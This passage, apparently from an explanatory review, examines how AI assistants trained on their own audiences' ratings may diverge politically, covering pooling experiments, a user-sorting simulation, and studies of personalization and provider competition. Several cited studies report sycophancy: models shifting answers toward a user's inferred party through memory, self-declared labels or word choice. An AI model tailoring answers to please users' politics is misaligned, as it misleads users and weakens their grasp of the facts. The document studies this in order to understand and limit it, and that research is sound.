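A developer can weaken the second link by pooling feedback, which means training each model partly on ratings from other models' users. Törnberg and colleagues tried this by replacing some of each copy's simulated audience with users drawn from the whole population.

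| Share of ratings from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, the copies learned from different random samples of the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough measure of how far chance alone separates two copies. The main experiment had no such measure. This suggests that the difference in audiences caused most of the original 31.9%. However, the researchers ran each level of pooling only once, on a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B).

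Extra ratings from the same one-sided audiences instead made the copies disagree more often. When the number of simulated users rating each question rose from 10 to 50, the share of questions on which the copies disagreed rose from 20.6% to 32.9%.

In the 2006 media model, common ownership removes a check on errors, but it might be useful for AI assistants because a company that runs several could easily pool their ratings. Separate companies would have to share data or agree on a common reference set, and they have commercial reasons not to. Someone would also have to decide how to weight each group's ratings. Pooled ratings would still measure approval, so they could reinforce any misconception that both parties share.

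### Simulating the whole loop

The simulation places 5,000 users and four assistants on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, while the assistants start close to zero. In each round, every user picks an assistant. The appeal of an assistant at position z to a user at position x is

−α|x − z|,

plus a bonus in some runs if she used it in the previous round. She is more likely to pick assistants with greater appeal, and α measures how much political distance matters to her. Each assistant then moves according to

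new z = z + η(f − z) − λz.

Here f is the average position in the feedback from the assistant's own users, η is how strongly it follows that feedback, and λ is how strongly training pulls it back toward neutral.

In the main run, with α = 4, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, small initial differences between assistants grow into lasting ones, and an assistant's final position has a correlation of 0.97 with its starting position. The divergence largely disappeared when Törnberg and colleagues shuffled the feedback among the assistants before each update, so that users could still sort by politics but the assistants no longer learned from their own audiences.

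The simulation is most useful for showing how strong the links have to be. When the assistants are still close together, its equations imply that their differences grow only if

0.41α > 1 + λ/η,

where 0.41 is users' average distance from the centre. With the main run's η and λ, α must exceed about 2.9. The gentler training in the model experiments corresponds to an η of about 0.018, which raises the threshold to 3.8.

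The experiment with people doesn't determine α, because the same gap in choices could come from strong reactions to small perceived differences or weak reactions to large ones. Törnberg and colleagues therefore try two assumptions about how much farther the less congenial assistant seems from the user. The table applies the threshold to each. The last column adds a habit bonus large enough to produce the 71% return rate, and this bonus lowers the threshold to about 1.8.

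| Party gap in choices | Extra distance to the less congenial assistant | α | Differences without habit | Differences with habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.2 | 1.0 | Shrink | Shrink |
| 10.3 points | 0.1 | 2.1 | Shrink | Grow |
| 19.9 points | 0.2 | 2.0 | Shrink | Grow |
| 19.9 points | 0.1 | 4.0 | Grow | Grow |

The main run uses values close to those in the last row, which favour the spiral most. The habit column may overstate the risk because it includes some people who return to an assistant for its politics, and α already includes them.

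Simulated users ignore price and quality, and their own opinions never change. They also respond to every small shift in an assistant's position. Real users see a few answers at a time, in private, and would have to notice a shift before acting on it. Törnberg and colleagues suggest testing this by letting people choose between the team's two trained copies without knowing which is which.

### One assistant that answers each side differently

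Users have less reason to sort themselves among assistants if a single assistant gives each of them answers they like. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training models on a balanced mixture of ratings, labeling each example as coming from a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral then answered the two groups differently on 19% to 24% of new questions. Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%, and GPT-OSS was inconsistent.

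These are single runs, but they suggest a weakness in pooling. Mixed ratings may keep models from diverging, but a model that can infer who gave each rating may learn to produce, for each side, the answers that side prefers.

The most realistic test of a commercial assistant found that its memory of past conversations moved answers slightly toward the user's own party. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. They asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated how far each answer favoured either party. The shift was 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The results are preliminary.

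The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. A user would find this slant hard to detect, since she doesn't see what the assistant tells other users.

Explicit labels have larger effects. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of survey questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. A progressive label barely changed the answers. The models may already assume that an anonymous questioner is progressive, or may lean that way themselves.

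Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed the model's side in 16.9% of pairs for models with publicly available weights and 4.2% for closed commercial ones. The paired terms aren't always exact synonyms, so some of these reversals may be responses to a difference in meaning rather than to the user.

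Commercial models vary in how they respond to users' politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) randomly varied the politics that users revealed to six models. GPT-5.5 accommodated both sides, Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives, and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly declined to take a position. Accommodation is therefore avoidable even when users reveal their politics.

Personalisation may not replace sorting, either. Fu and colleagues gave five models political personas, which changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far they then shifted toward the user. Someone who picked an assistant for its politics could likewise get both its general slant and answers tailored to her.

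*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an assistant whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. Users who understand this objective can subtract the predictable political tilt, as they do in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, but they still learn less because the advice also becomes less responsive to the facts. The distortion matters most when a user's politics and beliefs conflict, as when a supporter of a tax cut suspects that it failed, whereas echo chambers are usually thought to be worst when the two agree.

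A developer could instead look for one answer that both sides accept. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines neutrality this way and finds that, for every model except Grok, liberals on average approved of default answers more than conservatives did. Answers on the same issue received less approval when the user's prompt was politically charged than when it was neutral. An answer that both sides accept can still be wrong, but it gives neither side a political reason to leave.

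### When competition between providers helps users

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory more favourable to personalisation. In it, each provider wants to influence what users do rather than win their approval, as a drug company might if it offered doctors an AI assistant. Providers first commit to how their models will converse, and each user then picks the model that serves her best.

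Suppose two companies offer assistants to a doctor. Both care about her patients' health, but one also wants to sell a certain drug, and the other wants just as much to prevent its sale. If we add the two companies' aims, the commercial parts cancel and leave the doctor's own aim, her patients' health. If both companies wanted to sell the drug, adding their aims would not remove the bias.

Collina and colleagues call the general condition Weak Market Alignment. It requires that each provider's aims divide, at least roughly, into a separate part for each user. For each user, some weighted sum of the providers' parts, with no negative weights, must also come close to her interests. Any change that makes her better off then benefits at least one provider, which can win her business by offering it.

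When providers can personalise, this condition guarantees that every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knows only what all the providers know in common. This holds even if no single provider shares her interests.

The guarantee fails if each provider must offer the same model to everyone. Information that would help one user might lead another to do something the provider dislikes, so the provider may withhold it from both. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the assistants reveal essentially nothing useful. To restore the guarantee, they make the stronger assumption that some providers' aims are themselves weighted sums of users' interests, along with further assumptions about how conversations work.

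They checked both conditions on opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The weaker condition held approximately, and the fit improved as they added models. Errors were about 40% larger for the stronger condition. But a model's survey answers are a poor guide to the aims of a company that wants subscriptions.

The theory's most important assumption is that users can find out which assistant serves them best. Collina and colleagues imagine them trying several and learning how helpful each one is. That is plausible for a programmer, who can see whether the code runs, but a voter who asks how tariffs have affected the country may never learn which assistant was right. If she judges by agreement with her own beliefs instead, providers will compete to seem right to her, and personalisation will help them do it.
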